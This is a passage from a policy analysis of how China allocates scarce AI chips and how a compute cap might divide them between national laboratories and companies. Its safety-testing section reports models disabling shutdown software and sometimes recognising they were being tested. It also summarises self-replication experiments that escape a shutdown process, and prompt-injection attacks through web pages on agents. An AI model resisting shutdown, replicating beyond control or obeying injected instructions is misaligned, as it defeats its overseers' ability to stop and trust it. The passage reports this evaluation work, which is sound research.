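At least one university had obtained H200s or was about to. A procurement result of 21 October listed two of the cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). It is unclear whether the cards entered China under the research exception or through an intermediary. Two cards are useful for experiments with existing models but far too few to train a large one, so the purchase is weak evidence of what a more ambitious public laboratory could expect to get.

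Laboratories could also use imported chips by renting them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory almost certainly trained Intern-S1 on Nvidia hardware, which it may have bought before the restrictions or rented from a company. If Tencent or Alibaba rented out some of its H200s, a laboratory could use chips that had been allocated to a company.

### Huawei's priority at China's largest chipmaker

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had also begun to influence how China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), divided its output, and had put Huawei first. SMIC manufactures chips that other companies design, including the processors in Huawei's newer Ascend accelerators.

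SMIC's most advanced production lines are a bottleneck because export controls prevent it from buying the best chipmaking machines. It can make fairly advanced chips with older equipment, but the process takes more steps and more of the chips are faulty. Other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, need the same kind of production, so every silicon wafer SMIC processes for Huawei leaves less capacity for them.

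This is the clearest reported case of Beijing deciding who got a scarce input first, and it favored a private company, Huawei. The government presumably chose Huawei because its chips and large connected systems were the strongest Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The decision ranked chip designers but didn't determine who would use the chips. Huawei's customers include telecom operators, local governments, AI developers and laboratories.

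Peng Cheng probably gained from Huawei's priority, since the laboratory needs up to 20,000 Ascend 910C cards for Cloud Brain III. This does not establish that officials intervened to help it. Companies also benefited from Huawei's output, since Shenzhen's commercially run cluster has about 10,000 of the same cards. There is no confirmed account of how Huawei divides its chips among customers, or of whether officials tell it how to.

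SMIC's capacity has since become more important. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require licences when foreign manufacturers make advanced chips for Chinese companies. Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, which cites the Financial Times. Chinese designers that lose these suppliers will have to look for production in China, where Huawei reportedly has priority.

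The same rules restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. Commercial developers had met part of their needs abroad, without Beijing having to allocate chips among them. As access abroad shrinks, they are likely to press harder for domestic chips and for the H200s in Hong Kong.

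### The order to use domestic chips

Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case about projects further along. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

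The order probably affects the laboratories more than the reported bar on H200 purchases does, because whether the order applies depends on the source of the money and not on the buyer's legal form. Public funds would almost certainly pay for much of any new cluster at Peng Cheng, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab. BAAI's private status would not exempt a cluster that the city of Beijing helped finance. The order might contain exceptions for research, as the January rule on H200s did, but none has been reported.

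The laboratories could apparently keep using their existing Nvidia clusters, since the reported guidance concerned new and unfinished projects. The order would therefore put them at a growing disadvantage as those clusters aged and had to be replaced with Chinese ones. Peng Cheng, which already relies on Huawei's chips, would have the least to change.

The guidance requires state-funded bodies to buy Chinese chips but does not set any aside for them. There are also a great many of these bodies. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021, including for ordinary commercial facilities. A laboratory that gives up Nvidia chips has to compete with all the others for Ascend cards.

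Officials have put pressure on companies too. In 2025 they stopped the biggest technology firms from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Several provinces offered cheaper electricity to data centres with domestic chips, cutting some power bills by as much as half, the Financial Times reported. These subsidies helped offset the extra electricity that Chinese chips need for the same work. Companies could still apply for exceptions when they wanted chips for training, and ByteDance and Tencent each got an exception for about 10 EFLOPS of computing power.

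That difference fits what the chips can do. Goel reported that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic accelerators for inference, but most still rely on Nvidia for training, which is more demanding. If Beijing has only a few H200s to allocate, they would be most useful to teams that train leading models and already use Nvidia's software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would qualify on both counts, although it does much less pre-training than the big companies. Peng Cheng would gain less from a small batch of H200s, because its engineers have spent years adapting their software to Ascend.

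### State shareholdings in commercial developers

Some commercial AI developers also have public backing, because governments invest in them. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put more than 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. That is about a third of what Shenzhen's science bureau plans to spend in 2026 on all its laboratories and research platforms. Both amounts are public money for AI development, although the investors in Zhipu received shares that they may later sell at a profit.

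State-backed investors have reportedly also bought into DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the size of their stakes is unconfirmed. The available ownership figures are older, and later funding rounds will have changed them. In early 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84 per cent of the company, according to corporate records. Alibaba had acquired about 36 per cent of Moonshot by March 2024.

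A modest state stake would leave DeepSeek under its founder's control. If the company issued new shares equal to 10 per cent of the enlarged total and a state fund bought them all, Liang's holding would fall from 84 to about 76 per cent, and the fund could not outvote him. It might still have influence through a board seat, a contract or its connections in government.

The size of a state stake can be a poor guide to the influence it brings. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Chinese officials use such "special management shares" mainly to supervise media and internet companies. The arrangement may make it easier for ByteDance to work with the authorities, but there is no sign that ByteDance received its H200s because of it. Tencent received the same number, and both companies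 were among China's largest buyers of AI chips.

Minority stakes also do not make a company a state-owned enterprise, so they need not trigger the reported bar on H200 purchases. Officials told DeepSeek and other companies about the new purchases in July. Public money invested in a developer can therefore support work on Nvidia chips, while a data centre that the state funds directly has to use Chinese ones.

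Investing in a company is an attractive way for a local government to pursue its AI ambitions. Hangzhou, for instance, may gain tax revenue, jobs and a return on its shares if Zhipu does well. A laboratory's research and shared tools may instead benefit companies in other cities. But no state shareholder is confirmed to have obtained chips for a developer, so these investments are clearer evidence of political and financial support than of priority for compute.

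### How far these decisions show a preference for companies

Companies received nearly all the H200s whose destination is known, but priority also depends on how much of each buyer's request was met. In January ByteDance reportedly wanted more than 200,000, and its known deliveries amount to less than 5 per cent of that. The university that wanted two cards in October found a supplier for both. If a laboratory had asked for 500 H200s and received them all, officials would have treated it more generously than ByteDance, even though ByteDance received twenty times as many.

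An order of that size might also have gone unnoticed. Reporters who cover Nvidia's business in China focus on its largest customers, because their orders affect its revenue. The two university cards became known through a procurement notice, which laboratories with secret projects would have good reason not to publish. The figures for total deliveries are also too rough to rule out a few thousand unreported chips.

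January's policy change suggests that Beijing considered what the chips would be used for as well as who would use them. When officials wanted to keep imports close to zero, they made an exception for research. They later became more concerned about keeping up with American models and allowed imports for the companies that train China's best ones. On this reading, those companies came first because they seemed most able to turn H200s into competitive models quickly. The reported reasons for the easing in July and August support that interpretation, although Beijing has never published its criteria.

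Beijing also created much of the shortage itself. It could have admitted hundreds of thousands more H200s from Hong Kong but chose not to, mostly to preserve demand for Chinese chips. The episode therefore shows more about how officials weigh chipmakers against AI developers than about how they rank the developers. An international cap would count Chinese chips too, which would remove part of the reason for holding back imports.

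The evidence for the main events varies in strength. The US licensing figures come from official records, and Kress gave Nvidia's sales figure on an earnings call. Most accounts of Beijing's decisions rely on unnamed sources, and neither the NDRC nor the industry ministry answered Reuters' questions about the Hong Kong stockpile. The Financial Times and Reuters both reported deliveries of about 10,000 chips per company, so that figure is fairly credible. No published government document supports the reports of the SMIC intervention and the domestic-chip order, though the growing use of Chinese accelerators is consistent with both.

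Laboratories may also have done better than the H200 reports suggest, because those reports would not include deliveries of Chinese chips. Peng Cheng had at least part of its Ascend 910C cluster working by June 2026, when companies wanted the same cards. Either the laboratory's national status helped it get them, or Huawei was simply fulfilling a contract with a long-standing customer. Determining which would require knowing whether Huawei made commercial buyers wait while it supplied Peng Cheng, but neither organisation has published its delivery dates.

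## Could safety testing give the laboratories a separate claim to compute?

Safety testing gives the Shanghai AI Laboratory a good argument for some compute of its own under a cap. BAAI has a weaker claim, and the other two laboratories have hardly any. But testing a model takes far less compute than training one, and the Shanghai laboratory would be judging its own competitors.

### Why an agreement might reserve compute for testing

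A cap limits the compute that developers use, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous their models are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. Inspectors who only counted operations would miss the gains from better algorithms, so somebody would also have to test the models.

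Some proposals already combine the two kinds of check. A 2025 treaty proposal, summarised in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would require audits of any model above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development.

Most proposals for reserved compute concern safety research inside companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, says the US government could require AI companies to use a fixed percentage of their compute for safety research. In an example from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a developer increases research that doesn't advance capabilities from 4 per cent of its compute to 11 per cent. A national cap could reserve compute similarly, either by exempting a testing cluster or by requiring each government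 to set aside part of its allowance.

### What testers need

A thorough evaluation of a model requires more access than a public chatbot gives. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports on Shanghai's World AI Conference, Paul Triolo writes that evaluators need a model's internal data, copies saved at different stages of training, large systems for running and training models, and engineers who know how such models behave. People who have built a large model can recognise, for instance, when a model scored well only because the test questions were in its training data.

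DeepSeek V4 Pro is too large for ordinary office hardware. Its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1,600 gigabytes even at 8-bit precision. The superintelligence draft allows at most sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, and these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Under that draft, a team would have to work in a monitored facility to run the model at this precision.

The number of calculations is more modest. Suppose a team tests a model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5, in a million attempts at tasks of 100,000 tokens each:

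2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 8 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 0.1 per cent of the compute used to train GLM-5. The team might also retrain ten copies on 100 billion tokens each, to see which dangerous abilities extra training brings out. This would take another 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.5 per cent of GLM-5's training compute. A 1-EFLOPS cluster at 40 per cent utilisation could do both jobs in just over a week and examine more than forty such models a year. The cluster would make up less than 0.05 per cent of the AI capacity that China reported in June 2026.

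Research into making models safer can take much more compute than testing them, because it may involve training many experimental models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses as its baseline a developer that gives 5 per cent of its compute to safety research. The same share of China's capacity in June 2026 would be about 109 EFLOPS, nearly seven times the announced size of Cloud Brain III. A reserve for all safety research would therefore be far larger than one for testing alone.

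Outsiders can also do useful safety testing with few resources. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public interface, without free computing power or special access. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Checking this is easier with access to the model's internal calculations.

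### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing work

OpenCompass, the laboratory's evaluation system, now includes hundreds of tests for language and image models. It tests open and proprietary models the same way, so researchers can compare successive generations. Most of the tests measure abilities such as mathematics or programming, and a high score can be welcome or worrying.

The laboratory's safety programme, AI45, takes its name from the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. Its researchers study how models reach their answers, robot safety, and the risks of using AI in science.

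In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory applied it that month in a first risk report, for which Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

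Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated that report in February. They list 13 models from ten developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from their own laboratory. They tested for hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, in which an AI agent sets up copies of itself.

In the self-replication experiment, the researchers put each model in charge of an online service on a cluster and told it to keep the service available. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service. Simply restarting them did not help for long, because the process would shut those down too. To succeed, the model had to set up a separate installation that the process did not control. The researchers tested 18 models, all released by May 2025. These are some of the results:

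| Model | Started a new copy | Set up a separate installation | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Twelve of the 18 models never set up a separate installation, though newer agents may do much better. Liu and colleagues were most concerned about Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started many copies but usually failed. All the rates are multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten attempts per model, so small differences mean little. The instructions also told the models to "take appropriate measures" to keep the service running, so the experiment is better evidence of technical skill than of a wish to survive. The new copies also stayed on the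 same cluster.

Another experiment shows the limits of the laboratory's access. It used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents. After reading posts there, some agents rewrote the file that guides their behaviour. The researchers gave one rewritten file to four open models and attacked each with 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive instructions. The file reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-32B from 16 to 10 and on DeepSeek-V3.2 from seven to four, but changed the number by only one for each of the other two models. The researchers left out the leading closed models because of unspecified "practical constraints".

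The laboratory is not the only one doing this work. Concordia AI has since written a similar framework with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### BAAI and the China AI Safety and Development Association

BAAI has a model-testing platform, FlagEval, but its main contribution to safety is probably bringing people together, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Its annual conference has included a safety forum with foreign researchers such as Stuart Russell, and it helps with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about AI risks. These meetings need hardly any compute.

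*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests for advanced AI risks, developed mainly by researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The tests could easily be mistaken for the work of BAAI, a separate organisation that is also in Beijing.

BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists the other founding members as Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT, an electronics-industry research centre, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab were not on the list.

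The association is better described as a "network", which is what its Chinese name means. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Tsinghua provides its address and many of its leading staff, while the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT evaluate models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions, since the government's immediate priority at home was economic growth through AI. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory will receive chips.

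No single Chinese agency has the job of testing advanced models. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the NDRC share oversight. A laboratory that wanted chips reserved for testing might need the internet regulator to assign it the testing work and the NDRC to allocate the chips.

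### The case for a reserved share

Companies short of compute have a reason to cut safety testing first, because it neither improves their models nor serves customers. Several people at Chinese AI companies told Alvin Graylin, another of the conference's observers, that shortages lead developers to cut corners on safety. These people have an interest in saying so, because they want Washington to relax its export controls, but the incentive they describe is real, and a cap would strengthen it.

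Chinese companies publish few safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of them had released since 2021 and found specific safety results for 31, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Companies may have run other tests privately. Since basic tests need little computing power, the low figure probably reflects weak incentives more than a lack of chips, and a reserve alone would not change that.

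A shared testing cluster would still have advantages. Developers would not each need their own, results would be easier to compare, and a company could not quietly divert the chips to its next model. The Shanghai laboratory already has the tests and the engineers.

### Triolo's objection

Triolo admires the laboratory's technical work but points out that it develops advanced models, receives government support, has commercial activities and might evaluate its competitors. He sees little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

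Current Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a right to continuing access to a model during training, although regulators can inspect a public AI service's training data and algorithms. A national safety framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

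The laboratory can test any open model after release, and many of China's best are open. Its conflict of interest would do the most harm if it also had access to models before release. The laboratory builds its own models on Alibaba's Qwen, so seeing the next version early could help its researchers plan their next project. A harsh report on GLM could make the laboratory's own Intern-S2-Preview look better. The laboratory might also be too lenient, since it depends on companies for base models and on a government that wants Chinese AI to succeed.

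A laboratory could also misuse compute it received for safety testing. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can advance capabilities. An engineer who retrains a model to find out whether it can hack a bank also learns how to make it better at programming.

### Separate clusters and outside evaluators

A separate testing cluster would make misuse easier to detect, especially if an outside body kept records of every job. The cluster would need a low limit on the compute used in each training run. The Shanghai laboratory used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train Intern-S1, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run would let it train its usual models on the cluster. A ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would prevent that and still allow the retraining tests described above, which take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP each.

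Separate hardware would not stop evaluators from favouring their employer. The laboratory could move its testers into an independent organisation and bar them from returning to model development for a year or two. Alternatively, the government could give the cluster to CAICT, which doesn't compete in advanced models, and lend it engineers from Shanghai. In either case, somebody else should test the Intern models.

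Competitors can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), they nearly agreed on another exchange in 2026. Both the 2025 tests and the proposed exchange involved public models, so they are a poor precedent for sharing unreleased ones.

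Foreign evaluators would have less reason to favour a Chinese laboratory, but Beijing would worry about theft. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Washington has similar fears. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of training on American models' answers to copy their abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the charge groundless.

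Joint teams could reduce the risk by running foreign tests on a Chinese cluster, so that the weights never left the building. The hosts might copy the test questions and train future models to pass, so the visitors would need new questions each time.

### Whether other countries would accept the arrangement

Public ownership should make a testing cluster easier to inspect. The government could order a state laboratory to admit foreign inspectors, whereas a cloud company would have to protect its customers' data. One known site would also be easier to watch than chips scattered among many commercial data centres. But a state laboratory may have secret projects, and the government could later bar the inspectors or reassign the chips.

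The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a more acceptable host than Peng Cheng or BAAI, which are on the US Entity List over suspected military links. American evaluators might need a licence to share software or technical data with either of them. Peng Cheng's cyber range would suit tests of AI hacking, but other governments might suspect that the results would help the Chinese military. A new building used only for testing would be more reassuring than part of an existing cluster.

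Washington would probably want the same exemption for itself, though it has less testing compute to exempt. The US government's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lee and Hedlin. The centre's whole budget would buy at most 500 H200s at $30,000 to $40,000 each, or half an EFLOPS. Lee and Hedlin doubt that any US government body will have enough compute for its own tests. If American companies did most of the testing instead, Beijing could raise the same objection about conflicts of interest that Triolo raises about Shanghai.

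The distrust is mutual, and Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference told Graylin they doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Several still supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin also reports a proposal for the two countries to recognise each other's testing, using a shared set of tests. The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July with headquarters in Shanghai, could help develop these tests, but its 29 founding members include no major Western democracy.

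The US–China dialogue is a more likely place to start because Bessent expects it to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two governments could agree on shared tests and each run them on its own country's models. This would be the easiest version for Washington to accept because it wouldn't require foreign staff inside a laboratory or a special allowance of compute. For the same reason, it would be the least useful version for the Shanghai AI Laboratory when requesting chips.

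## Would a capped national allowance favour the laboratories over companies?

Under a cap, companies would probably keep most of the compute, and the four laboratories would get a protected share of a few per cent. Beijing has published no plan for dividing such an allowance, so this forecast rests on what Chinese leaders want from AI, what their advisers have proposed and how officials have rationed chips so far. A cap on cluster size or training runs would be better for the laboratories than a cap on chips, and Beijing could give them priority in an emergency.

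### Dividing 1,000 EFLOPS

Suppose an agreement left China with 1,000 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The country had 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If the four laboratories own roughly 1 per cent of that, they have about 26 EFLOPS between them. Here are four ways of dividing the allowance:

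| Rule | Laboratories | All other users | Cost to other users, compared with equal cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts for everyone | 10 EFLOPS | 990 EFLOPS | – |
| Laboratories keep what they have | 26 EFLOPS | 974 EFLOPS | 2% |
| 10% reserve for laboratories | 100 EFLOPS | 900 EFLOPS | 9% |
| 50% reserve for laboratories | 500 EFLOPS | 500 EFLOPS | 49% |

A 10 per cent reserve would give the laboratories ten times as much compute as equal cuts would, and everyone else only 9 per cent less. The laboratories' present share is uncertain. If it is 2 per cent, equal cuts would leave them 20 EFLOPS and others 980. The same reserve would then give the laboratories five times as much compute as equal cuts, and others about 8 per cent less.

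The cap would reduce other users' compute far more than the reserve would. These users have about 2,566 EFLOPS today. Equal cuts would take away 61 per cent of that, and the reserve would raise the loss to 65 per cent. Exempting the laboratories from any cut would take even less from other users than the reserve would, and officials could do it without giving the laboratories any wider priority.

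For companies that train models, however, the loss could be much larger than 9 per cent, because a lot of compute goes to inference, or running models for users. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research body, expects inference to take 85 per cent of the country's AI capacity as it grows towards 2030, 24 Chasa reports. If the government protected that share, 150 of the 1,000 EFLOPS would be left for training and research. With equal cuts, everyone outside the laboratories would have about 140. If the laboratories received a 10 per cent reserve and used it all for research, the others would have 50, a loss of almost two-thirds. A 50 per cent reserve would require switching off services that people already use.

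Officials could reduce the damage by taking capacity from underused data centres. Many Chinese centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity since the building boom of 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. If 90 EFLOPS came from centres running at 25 per cent, the country would lose about 23 EFLOPS of compute in use. But small, scattered centres are little use for training large models, so the laboratories would gain much more if the government closed those centres and let the laboratories install the same amount of compute in one place.

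The laboratories would also need money to buy the chips for their share. A hundred EFLOPS takes about 100,000 H200s, which would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at $30,000 to $40,000 each. That is at least four times what Shenzhen's science bureau plans to spend in 2026 on all its laboratories and research platforms. Without a much larger budget, a laboratory might be unable to use an allowance of 100 EFLOPS.

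### The case for putting the laboratories first

Beijing can tell a public laboratory what to work on, replace its director and check how it uses its chips. It has less control over Alibaba, which also answers to shareholders and customers. Without a cap, a company that wastes compute can buy more, but under a cap its waste uses up part of an allowance that China cannot enlarge, so officials would have a stronger reason to want direct control. No Chinese official is known to have made this argument about a cap, but it is consistent with how the leadership talks about technology.

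Zhengzhou Daily (2026) reported that Xi Jinping visited a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026 and called for full use of China's ability to concentrate its strength on major undertakings. He described self-reliance in science and technology as the "key" to making China a great modern country, according to China Daily's *Xi stresses role of sci-tech innovation* (2026).

Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already argued directly for concentrating computing power. He spoke in March 2024 as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Companies were then releasing so many similar language models that people spoke of a "battle of a hundred models". Zhang argued that this contest spread computing power too thinly and delayed a "sovereign" model, which China would build with its own infrastructure, data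 and workforce.

According to Yu in *Two Sessions on AI*, Zhang wanted the state to coordinate resources and form teams for AI as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite. He thought there was little time left to do this.

Some business leaders shared his concern. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the partly state-owned company iFlytek, asked the government to consolidate resources so that China could catch up with American developers, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024). Wang reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the battle of the models a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. Both men run large companies that could gain if smaller rivals lost their chips.

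Peng Cheng Laboratory can claim to be the kind of institution Zhang had in mind. It says on its website that it carries out the "new-style whole-of-nation system", and MERICS regards a visit by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang as a sign of the laboratory's growing importance.

But these appeals support concentration more clearly than they support laboratories. Even in 2024, Zhang wanted to combine academic and industrial resources. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's rise, he asked the government to concentrate resources on leading large-model companies and to cultivate "front-runners", as Ma, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*. He still wanted the state to build national clusters with Chinese chips, and he wanted it to refuse permission for new AI centres that failed a test of their ability to train or run large models.

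The official language leaves the choice between laboratories and companies just as open. In March 2024 the science minister, Yin Hejun, counted leading technology companies in the country's "national team" alongside the national laboratories, according to China Securities Journal (2024). An official could therefore concentrate chips at Alibaba or Huawei and still claim to be following Xi's instructions.

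The comparison with the bomb programme is also weak because the state was the only customer for nuclear weapons and had no private weapons companies to choose from. Language models have many customers, and most of China's leading teams already work for companies. The laboratories have a better claim to compute for work the market will not fund, such as basic science or some military research, than for training general-purpose models.

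### The case for putting companies first

Most of China's leading models come from companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu as top Chinese developers of open models. It lists none of the four laboratories. The list is partial and predates the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2-Preview, which reportedly matches some of these companies' models. But that model probably started from one of Alibaba's, so taking compute from Alibaba could weaken the laboratory too.

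Beijing also wants AI in factories, hospitals and public offices. Luong describes widespread adoption as the central organising principle of the AI Plus initiative. The government has subsidised users' access to existing models, and companies run most of the services that people use. According to Wang, use of models on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as much as in the whole of 2024. If the government moved a large part of the allowance to the laboratories, it would have to limit or reverse this growth.

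On 11 February 2026, two days after Xi's visit to the technology park, the State Council held a study session on AI. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave the lecture. Premier Li Qiang then called for large-scale commercial use of AI, more consumer spending on AI devices and services, and a better distribution of computing resources, according to Zhejiang Daily (2026). Zhou's lecture shows that his laboratory has access to the country's most senior officials. But Li's priorities would mainly require chips for companies that sell AI services.

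The technology park where Xi praised the concentration of resources is an example of public support for companies. The municipal government gives firms there free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), which cites the New York Times.

Beijing's AI strategy increasingly depends on the private sector to turn advanced AI into industrial products, according to Stefanie Kam, a China specialist writing for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. She thinks the state treats start-ups as "national champions". Many of her examples are companies that make chips or robots, so they are weaker evidence for companies that train language models.

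The government also has a financial stake in commercial success. Wang reports that in 2024 state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of the new money raised by Chinese venture funds across all industries. If Beijing took compute from AI start-ups, some of the losses would fall on public investors. Local officials usually change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. A company that opens an office or raises money may suit them better than a laboratory whose results take longer.

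Beijing might still let the laboratories train models and leave companies to run them. Many Chinese models are open, so Alibaba could serve a model from a Shanghai laboratory as easily as one of its own. This would allow both a large research reserve and wide commercial use. It would work only if the laboratories could train models that customers wanted, and none of them has recently shown that it can build a leading general-purpose model from scratch. Companies also learn from their users and would lose some of that advantage if another organisation did the training.

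### The laboratories as operators and testers

A third arrangement would leave the training of leading models to companies, some of them partly state-owned. The laboratories would run shared computing systems, write software for Chinese chips and test models. They would need some compute for research, but much less than a company that trains large models and serves millions of people. This arrangement would extend work the laboratories already do, though no official is known to have proposed it as a plan for a cap.

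MERICS reports that in July 2023 Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, iFlytek, China Mobile and the security company Qihoo 360 were assigned to develop national standards for language models under the Shanghai AI Laboratory's leadership. The laboratory did not need more compute than these companies to lead the work. MERICS describes the government as an "ecosystem orchestrator" that brings companies and laboratories together around national goals.

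State investment could give Beijing influence over the companies that train AI models. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that a 60 billion yuan national AI fund was reportedly finalising an investment in DeepSeek in 2026. She thinks the investment is meant more to coordinate DeepSeek's models with Chinese chips and the rest of the industry than to support one champion. She calls this "platform state capitalism", because the government manages many companies somewhat as a digital platform manages its sellers. If she is right, Beijing can steer a developer without moving the developer's chips to a public laboratory.

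The government is also building the tools to administer an allowance. By the end of March 2026, a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS, or 73 per cent, according to CGTN (2026). More than 80 per cent of national capacity was in eight hub regions, which would make it easier to count. Peng Cheng, which leads development of C2NET, could run part of a rationing system.

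Officials would not have to assign every chip under a cap. In 2024 the head of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, proposed a "unified national market" for computing services. The government could give each organisation an allocation and let it rent out what it did not need. A laboratory could then receive a generous share without leaving chips idle, but it might be tempted to earn money by renting them to companies instead of doing research.

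Better management would be especially valuable when China could not add chips. Zhang Yunquan said in 2025 that the country's few high-end AI centres trained models at no more than 30 per cent efficiency. Raising efficiency from 30 to 40 per cent would increase useful work by a third, as if the allowance had grown from 1,000 to 1,333 EFLOPS. Peng Cheng's scheduling network and BAAI's FlagOS software could help raise efficiency even if neither laboratory trained a leading model.

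Companies might resist the arrangement. Peng Cheng would need detailed information about their computing jobs, and a scheduler that also trained models could put its own work first. MERICS doubts that companies will readily set competition aside and share resources.

This division of work still seems the most likely outcome of a cap on chips. It would protect commercial services, give the laboratories useful tasks and let Beijing keep its influence over the companies. The laboratories might receive 3 to 5 per cent of a 1,000-EFLOPS allowance, or 30 to 50 EFLOPS. That would preserve roughly what they have now and leave room for a testing cluster and some new research. The range is a judgement based on the laboratories' present size and the preference given to leading companies in the H200 approvals.

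### How the design of the cap would matter

A cap on chips held creates the hardest contest, because every accelerator a laboratory receives leaves fewer for everyone else. Since the cap covers chips used for inference as well as training, officials would have to compare a laboratory's research with a hospital's AI service or a company's next model. Commercial developers have their best case under this kind of cap, because they can point to both popular products and strong models.

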